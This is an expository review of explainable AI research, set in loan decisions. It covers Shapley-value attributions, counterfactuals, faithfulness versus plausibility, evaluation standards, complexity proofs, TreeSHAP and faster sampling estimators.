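# Efficiency, human alignment and evaluation standards in explainable AI research

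## What explanations of AI models are, and what is asked of them

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that explains why a machine-learning model gave the output it did. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, sometimes billions of them, until its outputs fit past data, so nobody writes its rules by hand. The resulting model can be accurate without even its builders knowing which facts about a case led to its output. Developers want explanations to help them find faults, and regulators want them to check whether a system complies with the law. People affected by a decision may want to understand it, dispute it or get a better result next time.

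Lending is the field's standard example. A bank trains a model on past loans, the model gives each new applicant a risk score, and the bank refuses those who score too high. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that in the United States the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require the lender to give its reasons. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a refused applicant a right to a clear and meaningful explanation in some circumstances. These laws leave open what counts as a good reason when it has to come from a model.

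### Five ways to explain one refusal

A feature attribution gives each input feature (each item of data that goes into the model) a number for its contribution to one output. For example, a bank might use a model that scores applicants' risk from 0 to 100, and refuse anyone who scores above 80. If an applicant scores 90 and the average applicant scores 50, the attribution might assign 25 of the 40 points above average to low income and 15 to debt. When the input is a picture, features are pixels or patches of pixels, and the numbers usually appear as a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image.

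A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case with a different outcome, rather than the contributions of the model's inputs. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, using a loan as an example. A bank rejects an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have lent to the same person on £45,000. Their ideal counterfactual changes the applicant's data as little as possible, but they note that the smallest change is not always the most useful, since some facts about a person are hard to alter. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a different one in future, and a counterfactual can do this without the bank disclosing how its model works.

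Counterfactual explanations are easy to read, but people can easily infer too much from them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. A bank rejects her application and advises her to raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to earn $5,000 more a year, save it, and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that the advice will still hold when she is older and earns more, and that a balance above $14,000 would work as well as that exact sum. With a complex model, either assumption can fail, and she cannot tell this from the counterfactual. The paper proposes a card that states the limits next to the advice. In its worked example, which uses German credit data, the applicant is advised to build up savings of 100 marks, with a note on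 the card that this works only as long as she does not open a checking account.

A loan officer who has to approve or overrule the model may find similar past cases more useful. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a display that lists the five most similar past cases with the same prediction. In the paper's example, the model had predicted "bad" for all five borrowers, but only four had fallen at least 90 days behind on payments. The display therefore also gives the officer a hint of how often the model errs on similar applicants.

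Concept explanations use ideas that a person would name instead of raw inputs. In an example from *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), the model scores a bird photograph for named concepts and then classifies it by a weighted sum of those scores. "A red head" counts most towards the red-headed woodpecker, and the absence of "a rosy breast" adds a little. Chen and colleagues took a similar approach to credit risk, sorting 23 features into ten named groups, such as delinquency and length of credit history, each with its own small risk model. For one applicant with a predicted default risk of 95.2%, those two groups counted most, at 1.973 and 1.947 points.

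Their model is also readable by design because it displays the arithmetic that produces the score. Anyone with a calculator could therefore check a refusal. For example, an applicant whose external risk estimate is 33 falls below four thresholds (64, 71, 76 and 81) and receives 0.782, 0.748, 0.595 and 0.768 points for them. A fixed adjustment of −1.094 brings the total to 1.799. The model converts a total like this into a probability for each of ten groups, and a weighted sum of those probabilities gives the final risk.

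Researchers call such a model interpretable by design, or intrinsic; a short decision tree is the simplest case. Most attributions and counterfactuals are instead post-hoc explanations, computed after training for models that were not built to be readable. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer readable models where they are feasible, but point out that large language models have no known readable equivalent, so post-hoc methods are often the only option. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must itself be verified. Their example is attention, the weights that set how much a language model draws on different words. Many researchers took these weights to be self-explanatory until several studies cast doubt on that view.

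### The Shapley value

The split into 25 and 15 follows a rule from game theory, where the Shapley value divides the proceeds of a joint venture among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it the basis of SHAP, which has become one of the most widely used explanation methods. The features take the place of the players, and the sum to divide is the gap between this applicant's output and the average output. A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution, with a fixed weighting, over all subsets of the other features:

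φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known.

For the refused applicant, v is 50 with neither feature known, 70 with income only, 60 with debt only and 90 with both. With two features the formula gives each marginal contribution a weight of one half, as *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) writes out, which amounts to averaging over the two orders in which the facts could come to light:

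| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 70 − 50 = 20 | 90 − 70 = 20 |
| Debt first | 90 − 60 = 30 | 60 − 50 = 10 |
| Average | 25 | 15 |

The two values add up to 40, which is 90 minus 50. Game theorists call this property the efficiency axiom; it has nothing to do with computing speed. Income alone adds 20 points and debt alone adds 10. The other 10 arise only from the combination, and the formula splits them evenly. A reader who sees just "25 and 15" therefore cannot tell that a quarter of the gap depends on having both problems at once.

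Lundberg and Lee use a uniqueness theorem to argue for Shapley values. Among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The attributions must add up to the model's output, an absent feature must receive zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features.

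The theorem takes v as given, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that v can be chosen in different ways and that the choice matters. When an applicant's debt is treated as unknown, one could average the model's output over the debts of all applicants, or only over those of applicants with the same income. The two averages differ when income and debt are correlated. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a declined applicant whose leading factor changes with the credit profiles chosen for comparison, even though her record and the model stay the same. This is a problem for a lender that must tell her the main reason it declined her.

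### Low cost, human fit and agreed tests

Much of the field's work pursues three goals, and the first is efficiency, which here always means reducing the computation that explanations need. Researchers usually measure this computation in model calls, where one call evaluates the explained model on one input. The Shapley example needed four values of v for two features, and the number doubles with each added feature, so Chen and colleagues' 23 features would need more than eight million. A bank that explains every refusal has to repeat the computation each time. One response is to train a second model, called an amortised explainer, to output explanations directly. Developers train it once, and each new explanation then takes little computation.

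Explanations also have to suit the people who receive them. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bank that uses a model for loan decisions. A rejected applicant wants to know which few factors to change. A loan officer wants to see similar customers before signing off on a decision, while an executive wants assurance about the model as a whole rather than about individual customers. The applicant therefore needs a local explanation, which covers a single output, and the executive needs a global one, which covers the model's overall behaviour.

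The phrase "human-aligned explanation" is ambiguous. It can mean that an explanation's content or form suits the way people seek, understand and use reasons. Counterfactuals arguably fit this meaning since, as Günther and colleagues note, they match how people naturally reason about cause and effect. The phrase can also mean that an explanation agrees with what people already believe. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) uses this second standard when it scores medical heatmaps by their overlap with the areas where a radiologist would expect to see disease, and Lundberg and Lee cited agreement with human intuition as an advantage of SHAP. Such agreement is welcome when the model is sound. But if a loan model relies heavily on postcodes, an explanation that names income and debt will satisfy the loan officer and conceal the fault, while a truthful one will look wrong to him because the model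 is at fault. "Human-aligned" is more useful as a term for the first meaning, since the second is already called plausibility.

Researchers have not agreed on how to test explanations, partly because there are so many measures to choose from. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation quality, but no standard protocol or consensus on which measures to apply. They list efficiency, plausibility and faithfulness as separate aims, and a method can do well on one and badly on another. Of 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 44.1% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem in their work.

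### Looking right and being right

Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness, also called correctness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. For images, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful heatmap as one that marks all regions that substantially influence the output, and no others.

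A heatmap can look right and still misrepresent what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a test that needs no human judge. The researchers replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the heatmaps. A map of what the network learned should change when the weights are randomised. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same, and maps from integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network. Plain gradient maps and ordinary GradCAM did change. The maps that failed resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the model or its training data. Someone who sees a neatly outlined bird may therefore wrongly conclude that the classifier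 relied on the bird.

Training a classifier to produce sensible-looking heatmaps can improve the heatmaps much more than it reduces the classifier's reliance on misleading cues. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed items of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added misleading cues, such as a coloured square in the corner that often went with the right answer. They then trained classifiers to keep their heatmaps on the clothing. The share of heatmap weight in the right place rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on pictures where the cue no longer matched the answer rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures with the background removed worked better, with average accuracy gains of up to 4.8 points. The pictures are artificial, and natural shortcuts may behave differently, but the result casts doubt on the assumption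 that a model with sensible-looking explanations has learned to use the right features.

The same problem arises when language models explain their own answers in writing. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), these explanations can convince readers while leaving out the factors that influenced the answer, and people often find them persuasive even when the answer is wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot test whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that users' success on a task does not show that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions,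 even though the highlights misdescribe the model every time.

Faithfulness comes in degrees, and some researchers doubt that any method will ever be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness necessary in most cases, but it is not enough, since a correct explanation may still be too coarse to tell anyone much.

### Levels of evaluation and kinds of evidence

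In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) criticized much of the field for judging explanations on the principle that "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation, which researchers still use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with the intended users on their real task. For example, loan officers might decide actual applications with and without explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how well explanations written by other people help with the same task. Such studies are slow and expensive. Human-grounded evaluation also tests explanations with people, often laypeople, but on a simpler task. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, or work out what change would make the model give a different output. In forward simulation, they see an explanation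 and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, a computer scores explanations without human participants, using a formal stand-in for quality such as how few features they mention. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the stand-in, though they also allowed it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. Machine-learning researchers have still tended to use automatic tests. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024; 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included a user study.

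Different kinds of evidence support different conclusions about explanations. A mathematical proof can show that no algorithm computes a given explanation quickly for every model of a certain class, whatever the hardware, though the models in use may avoid the hard cases. Computational experiments measure a method's speed and accuracy on the models and data tested, but neither they nor proofs can show that an explanation helps a person.

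Experiments with people are needed to show whether explanations improve decisions or lead to overreliance, where people follow a model's advice when it is wrong. The results of a single experiment hold for its own task and participants. Pooled analyses combine results from many experiments, often using Hedges' g, a standardised difference between two group means. They can also estimate human-AI synergy, the amount by which a person with AI outperforms the better of the two alone, which is negative if the pair does worse.

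Observing people at work shows whether they use explanations and for what, but rarely isolates the effect of those explanations. Standards documents record what institutions have agreed to require, but an explanation can meet a requirement without helping the person who receives it. Review articles summarize what researchers have studied and where they disagree, though their conclusions are no more reliable than the studies they cover.

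## Mathematical proofs about the cost of explanations

The Shapley formula uses every subset of the features, and d features have 2^d subsets, so 30 features require 1,073,741,824 values of v. If a bank fills in the unknown features from one fixed reference applicant, each value takes one model call. At a millisecond per call, explaining a single refusal takes about 12 days. Averaging over 200 reference applicants, the number that *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) used in its experiments, would take almost seven years. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes exact computation as generally infeasible above 20 features.

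These figures are for applying the formula literally, but some models allow a shortcut. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If the features are independent, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average, so 30 features take 30 multiplications. Proofs can show which other models have a shortcut and which almost certainly do not.

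### What NP-hard and #P-hard mean

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. For an input with d features, doubling d multiplies the number of steps by eight if it grows as d^3, but squares it if it grows as 2^d.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" is easy to check once someone supplies a solution. In the satisfiability problem, for example, the task is to decide whether any assignment of yes-or-no variables meets every condition in a list. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one would make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it. The class #P contains the corresponding problems of counting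 solutions. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P, and researchers generally regard such problems as much harder than those in NP.

Shapley values are linked to counting by the efficiency axiom. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, consider models that accept (1) or reject (0) an input made up of n yes-or-no features, with all 2^n inputs equally likely. The Shapley values add up to the model's output minus its average output, and the average is just the share of inputs that the model accepts. It follows that:

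number of accepted inputs = 2^n × (output − sum of the Shapley values)

Suppose a model accepts anyone who has a job or a guarantor, and an applicant has both. Each feature then has a Shapley value of 1/8, and the formula correctly gives 4 × (1 − 1/4) = 3 accepted inputs. Counting the accepted inputs of large logical models is #P-hard. A fast algorithm for these models' Shapley values would also count their accepted inputs quickly, so computing the values is at least as hard.

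*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proved the converse for independent features. Anyone who can compute a model's average output quickly can also compute its Shapley values quickly. For yes-or-no features, the method recomputes the average under several sets of feature probabilities and solves the resulting equations. By this test, Shapley values are easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees but #P-hard for logistic regression, although it is one of the simplest classifiers in use. Logistic regression computes a linear score and uses a curve to convert it into a probability. The score is easy to explain, so the difficulty depends on whether the user asks about the score or the probability.

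### Three variants of the Shapley value

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to three definitions of v. Let f be the model, x the case to explain and S the set of known features. Baseline SHAP takes the remaining features from a fixed reference case r, so that v(S) = f(x_S; r_rest). Interventional SHAP averages f(x_S; z_rest) over cases z drawn from the data, whether or not z matches x on the features in S. Conditional SHAP averages f(z) only over cases z that match x on every feature in S. Interventional and conditional SHAP correspond to the two ways of averaging over an applicant's unknown debt, and they are equal when the features are independent.

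The results also depend on assumptions about the data. The simplest is that features are independent. Another is that the data follow an empirical distribution, where the only possible cases are the rows of a finite dataset. The most general assumption in the paper is a hidden Markov model, which includes the other two as special cases. In this model, an unobserved state changes from one feature to the next and influences each feature's value.

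| Model | Baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, tree ensembles for regression, linear regression, weighted automata | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time if features are independent; NP-hard for empirical data; #P-hard for hidden Markov data |
| Tree ensembles for classification | NP-hard | NP-hard for empirical data; #P-hard for independent or hidden Markov data | As for interventional |
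| Neural networks (sigmoid and recurrent ReLU) | Hard | Hard, even if features are independent | Hard, even if features are independent |

"Hard" covers several complexity classes here, but for each, a polynomial-time algorithm would disprove a widely held belief about computation. A weighted automaton reads a sequence one symbol at a time, multiplies by a matrix for each symbol and outputs a number. The proofs that a polynomial-time algorithm exists convert trees and linear models into weighted automata, then compute the Shapley sum with a few operations on automata instead of listing the subsets.

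Tree ensembles appear in two rows because they can combine their trees in two ways. A regression ensemble adds up its trees' outputs, so its Shapley values are the sums of the trees' Shapley values, and an algorithm can explain each tree separately. This shortcut fails for a classifier that takes a vote, because voting applies a threshold.

The hardness proof for voting ensembles turns a satisfiability problem into an ensemble. Given m conditions, Marzouk and colleagues build one tree per condition, which votes yes if the condition holds and an extra feature is on. They add m − 1 trees that always vote no. A majority of the 2m − 1 trees then votes yes only if all m conditions hold and the extra feature is on. The reference case has every feature off and the explained case has every feature on, so the subsets in the Shapley formula cover every assignment. The extra feature's Shapley value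 is positive exactly when some assignment meets all the conditions, so computing it would solve the satisfiability problem.

A bank may therefore be able to compute exact values for an ensemble's risk score, but not for a yes-or-no decision made by a vote of the ensemble's trees. The neural-network proof also uses voting. Deciding whether a voter in a weighted vote can ever change the result is a known hard problem, and a small sigmoid network can simulate such a vote.

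### How TreeSHAP avoids listing subsets

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, the best-known exact shortcut. One of its examples is a tree that splits patients first by fever and then by cough. The tree predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Each split divides the training cases in half, so the average risk is 20, and an explanation for a patient with both symptoms must account for the 60 points above that average.

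The slow method chooses a subset of features to treat as known, then walks down the tree. At each split on a known feature, it follows the branch that matches the patient's value. If the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. It repeats the walk for every subset.

TreeSHAP makes one walk for all subsets together. It can do this because a leaf's contribution depends only on the features on the path to it, and because a subset's weight in the Shapley formula depends only on its size. The algorithm therefore keeps a short table with one entry per subset size:

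1. At each question, it extends the table by the new feature. Subsets that contain the feature follow the patient's branch, while the others divide between both branches in proportion to the training cases.
2. If the path has already asked about that feature, it first removes the earlier entry.
3. At a leaf, it takes each feature on the path out of the table in turn. This leaves the combined weight with which subsets of the other features reach the leaf.
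4. It multiplies that weight by the leaf's value and by the difference that knowing the feature makes, and adds the result to the feature's total.

For the leaf worth 80, removing fever leaves cough as the only other feature. The empty subset and the subset containing cough each have a Shapley weight of ½. Half of the first weight and all of the second reach the leaf, so the combined weight is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾. Knowing about the fever raises the share that passes the fever question from ½ to 1, a difference of ½, so fever receives 80 × ¾ × ½ = 30 points. Cough receives the other 30 by the same calculation.

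A path of depth D contains at most D features, and removing one takes at most about D steps, so each leaf takes at most about D² steps. For T trees with up to L leaves each, the running time is O(TLD²), where the O means "up to a constant factor". The slow method takes O(TL2^d), where d is the number of features. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 over 100 features in 0.08 seconds. For trees of that size, TLD² is about 100 million, while the 2^d factor alone is 2^100, a 31-digit number.

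Polynomial-time algorithms can still be slow when trees are deep. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) timed TreeSHAP on five text-classification ensembles, with trees up to 100 levels deep, and found it took between 27 and 1,707 milliseconds per case. Faster successors have other drawbacks. The preprocessing in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) includes a term that grows as 3^D, where D is the tree depth, which is 729 at depth 6 but 43 million at depth 16. Linear TreeSHAP is numerically unstable, so rounding errors can make its results inaccurate even though the method is exact in theory.

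Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, largely removed the effect of depth. They let the model see each of the other features with probability p and average a feature's contribution over all p from 0 to 1, instead of tracking subset sizes. In the fever example, the weight for a given p is (1 − p) × ½ + p × 1, which again averages ¾. Eight fixed values of p were enough to reach the accuracy limit of single-precision arithmetic. On 12 benchmark models, the method ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on ordinary processors. Its code is now part of XGBoost, a widely used library for tree ensembles.

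### Tensor trains and parallel computation

In October 2025, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz extended exact computation of Shapley values to a broader class of models in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*. Any model with 30 yes-or-no features is in principle a table of 2^30 outputs. A tensor train stores such a table as a chain of small arrays, one per feature. Each feature's value selects a matrix from its array, and multiplying these matrices in order gives the output. The subset weights in the Shapley formula can also be stored as a tensor train. If the model and the data distribution can be too, the three chains can be merged array by array, and one sequence of matrix products gives the interventional Shapley values. The problem is #P-hard for general tensor networks, whose arrays can be connected in any pattern.

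The paper also proves that the tensor-train problem belongs to the class NC², which means that with enough processors, the running time grows only with the square of the logarithm of the problem's size. The running time falls because many processors can multiply neighbouring pairs of matrices at the same time. This reduces 1,024 matrices to 512, then 256, and to a single matrix after ten rounds, whereas one processor would need 1,023 steps. The same bound holds for decision trees, linear models and tree ensembles that add up their trees' outputs.

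The theorem is about waiting time, since parallel processors do not reduce the total work. The number of processors must also grow with the problem. For n features, building the subset weights takes on the order of n³ processors, or about a million for 100 features. The theorem leaves out constant factors and does not predict how fast a given graphics card would be.

The same technique gives a partial result for binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Shapley values are hard to compute even for networks with one hidden layer, but they can be computed in polynomial time if the width of the layers stays below a fixed limit. Converting the network to a tensor train takes time proportional to R^W, where W is the width and R measures how many inputs a neuron needs before it switches on. With R = 3, this factor is about 59,000 for a width of 10 and about 5 × 10^47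 for a width of 100, so computing exact values is realistic only for very narrow networks.

### Hard to compute exactly, easier to approximate

These worst-case proofs use ensembles built to encode satisfiability problems, which no bank would train, and they do not show how often trained models are as difficult to explain. They also concern exact values, and *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* leaves approximation to future work. In practice, sampling a small share of the subsets can work well. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) obtained small errors on a 30-feature problem with 2,281 model calls, instead of the 1.07 billion needed to evaluate every subset.

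*Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) studies Shapley values for training examples instead of features. It describes cases in which writing down the exact value takes exponential time, but approximating it to within 2^−n takes only polynomial time. It also shows that, under a different measure of error, similarly precise approximations can't be computed in polynomial time unless every #P problem can be solved in polynomial time.

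Arenas and colleagues found a more serious limit for models that accept an input if it meets any one of a list of rules, such as "has a job and a guarantor". Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably approximate the Shapley values of such models to within a fixed percentage, even if each rule has at most two conditions and none is negated. It is also computationally hard to determine which of two features has the larger Shapley value.

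These results matter less to a loan officer than they might seem to, because the approximation proofs rely on values that are zero or extremely small. Guaranteeing a percentage error requires distinguishing zero from a tiny value, but someone who wants to know whether income counted for 25 points or 15 can accept an error of half a point. Such an estimate is not enough for a regulator who wants proof that a feature had no influence at all, or for a lender that must name the main reason when two features are nearly tied.

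### Fast answers to a different question

A tractable variant is useful only if it answers the user's question. Suppose a model scores low-income applicants at 90 and everyone else at 10, and does not use postcodes. Half of the applicants have low incomes. Nearly all of them live in the north, and nearly all of the others live in the south. For a low-income northerner, interventional SHAP attributes all 40 points above the average to income and none to the postcode. Conditional SHAP attributes about 20 to each, because the postcode predicts the score almost as well as income does.

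Someone checking whether the model uses postcodes needs the interventional answer, while someone studying how far a postcode predicts an applicant's treatment may prefer the conditional one. If the model is a decision tree and the data are a finite set of past applicants, computing the interventional answer takes polynomial time, but computing the conditional one is NP-hard. A developer who picks the interventional variant for its speed is therefore also choosing which question to answer.

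Lundberg and colleagues defined TreeSHAP's target as a conditional average, but Van den Broeck and colleagues gave an example in which the algorithm does not compute the exact conditional values. They also proved that, under the usual assumptions, no corrected version could compute them in polynomial time.

The most common version of TreeSHAP estimates the effect of unknown features from the share of training cases in each branch, so its explanation can depend on how the tree is arranged. In the postcode example, TreeSHAP gives 40 points to income and none to the postcode when the tree splits only on income. Another tree could split on the postcode first and income second, and still give every applicant the same score. TreeSHAP would then give each feature about 20 points. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge this inconsistency and attribute the version's popularity to its speed. *Explainable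 AI for Trees* describes an alternative that compares the applicant with R background cases in O(TRL) time. Its interventional values depend only on the model's outputs and the background cases, so both trees would receive the same explanation.

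## Measured speed and accuracy of cheaper post-hoc methods

TreeSHAP works only on tree-based models. A bank that scores applicants with a neural network, or rents a model it can reach only over the internet, has to estimate Shapley values from a limited number of model calls. Researchers have reduced the computation required by choosing the calls more carefully, training a second model to output explanations directly, or reusing predictions the model has already made.

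### Shapley values as a regression

Most of the better sampling methods build on KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with SHAP. It relies on the fact that Shapley values solve a regression problem. The task is to find one number φᵢ per feature so that the numbers for the known features add up to something close to v. The Shapley values minimise

Σ w(|S|) × [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ ]², with w(s) = 1 / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ]

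The outer sum runs over every subset S except the empty and full ones, and the inner sum runs over the features in S. d is the number of features, and C(d, s) is the number of subsets of size s. The φᵢ must also add up to v(all features) − v(∅).

For the refused applicant in the introduction, income alone adds 20 points and debt alone adds 10. Values of 20 and 10 would fit these two subsets exactly, but the values have to add up to 40. Because both subsets have the same weight, the best compromise raises each value by 5, which gives the Shapley values of 25 and 15.

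KernelSHAP avoids evaluating every subset by sampling some of them and fitting the regression to those. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) improved the choice of subsets. A leverage score measures how much a single data point, here a subset, can influence a regression. Musco and Witter proved that all subsets of the same size have the same score. Their method, LeverageSHAP, therefore picks a size at random, with every size equally likely, and then a random subset of that size. By contrast, with 30 features, KernelSHAP's basic scheme picks single features about eight times as often as subsets of 15.

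LeverageSHAP is guaranteed to reach a nearly optimal fit with a number of calls roughly proportional to d log d, but this does not guarantee a small percentage error for each feature. In experiments, its error was about 50% lower than that of the optimised KernelSHAP in the widely used SHAP software.

### Why sampling in pairs works

Both methods become more accurate with paired sampling, which means that whenever they evaluate a subset, they also evaluate its complement, the set of all the other features. Researchers used this trick for years without knowing why it helped so much. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a general explanation in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. Any v is the sum of an odd part and an even part, where Sᶜ is the complement of S:

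v_odd(S) = [ v(S) − v(Sᶜ) ] / 2 and v_even(S) = [ v(S) + v(Sᶜ) ] / 2

Only the odd part affects the Shapley values, as the refused applicant shows:

| Known features | v | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | −20 | 70 |
| Income | 70 | 5 | 65 |
| Debt | 60 | −5 | 65 |
| Both | 90 | 20 | 70 |

In the odd part, income adds 25 points whether it comes first (from −20 to 5) or second (from −5 to 20), and debt adds 15 either way. In the even part, each feature subtracts 5 if it comes first and adds 5 if it comes second, so its average contribution is zero. Evaluating a subset and its complement gives one exact value of the odd part, so paired sampling keeps the even part from affecting the estimate.

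The odd part also explains the results of a related method, PolySHAP. KernelSHAP's regression has one number per feature, so it has no term for the 10 points that arise only when income and debt are both known. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) added terms for combinations of features in *PolySHAP*. After fitting, the method divides each combination's number equally among its members. For the applicant, it finds 20 for income, 10 for debt and 10 for the combination, then splits the last 10 to get 25 for income and 15 for debt. They also proved that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives exactly the same estimates as PolySHAP with a term for every pair, although KernelSHAP never fits those terms.

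To do better than paired sampling, an estimator therefore has to model combinations of at least three features. There are 166,650 such triples among 101 features, and the time to solve the regression grows with the square of the number of terms. OddSHAP, the method that Fumagalli and colleagues propose, looks for the few that matter:

1. It evaluates v on pairs of complementary subsets.
2. It fits an ensemble of decision trees that predicts v from which features are known. From these trees it reads off the strongest combinations with an odd number of members, since even-sized ones cancel out.
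3. It repeats the regression with the single features and the selected combinations, using about one term for every ten calls.

With fewer than ten calls per feature, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the fitted trees, which TreeSHAP can compute exactly.

### Accuracy for a given number of calls

Fumagalli and colleagues compared 11 estimators on 30 predictions from each of eight problems. The table gives mean squared errors at about 100 calls per feature for OddSHAP and two of its strongest competitors. RegressionMSR also fits trees to the sampled values, then uses the remaining errors to correct the result.

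| Problem (number of features) | Calls | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, film reviews (14) | 1,440 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Estate (15) | 1,722 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| ViT16, photographs (16) | 1,705 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Cancer (30) | 2,281 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| IL60, synthetic (60) | 5,521 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
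| CG60, synthetic (60) | 5,521 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| NHANES, health survey (79) | 5,864 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crime (101) | 11,126 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Average rank among all methods | | 3.25 | 2.62 | 1.50 |

OddSHAP has the best average rank across the eight problems, but its advantage comes from tree models. On the two neural networks, DistilBERT and ViT16, RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate. The other six problems use tree ensembles because TreeSHAP can compute exact Shapley values to compare the estimates with. Anyone using such a model in practice could also run TreeSHAP, so they would not need an estimate.

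FFD-RD, another method in the comparison, assumes that combinations of five or more features have no effect. Its error was less than a sixth of OddSHAP's on the cancer problem but about 35 times OddSHAP's on DistilBERT. Such combinations evidently matter more in these neural networks than in the trees.

Squaring the errors also makes the differences between methods look larger than they are. On the cancer problem, OddSHAP's mean squared error is nearly eight times smaller than LeverageSHAP's, but the typical errors, in units of the model's output, are about 0.002 for OddSHAP and 0.006 for LeverageSHAP. Experiments with people would be needed to find out whether users notice improvements of this size.

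### Choosing the next call from earlier results

These estimators sample subsets without regard to which features have mattered so far. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier results to choose each new pair of subsets. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates each v(S) and the uncertainty of that estimate. It then evaluates the pair that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values.

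ShaplEIG, a predecessor of ShapleyOG, needed up to 23 hours for a run of 2,048 calls, largely because it refitted its statistical model so often. ShapleyOG models only the odd part and refits only when the number of calls reaches a power of two. These and some other changes cut the extra computation on the 101-feature crime problem from 18 hours to less than a minute, with similar accuracy.

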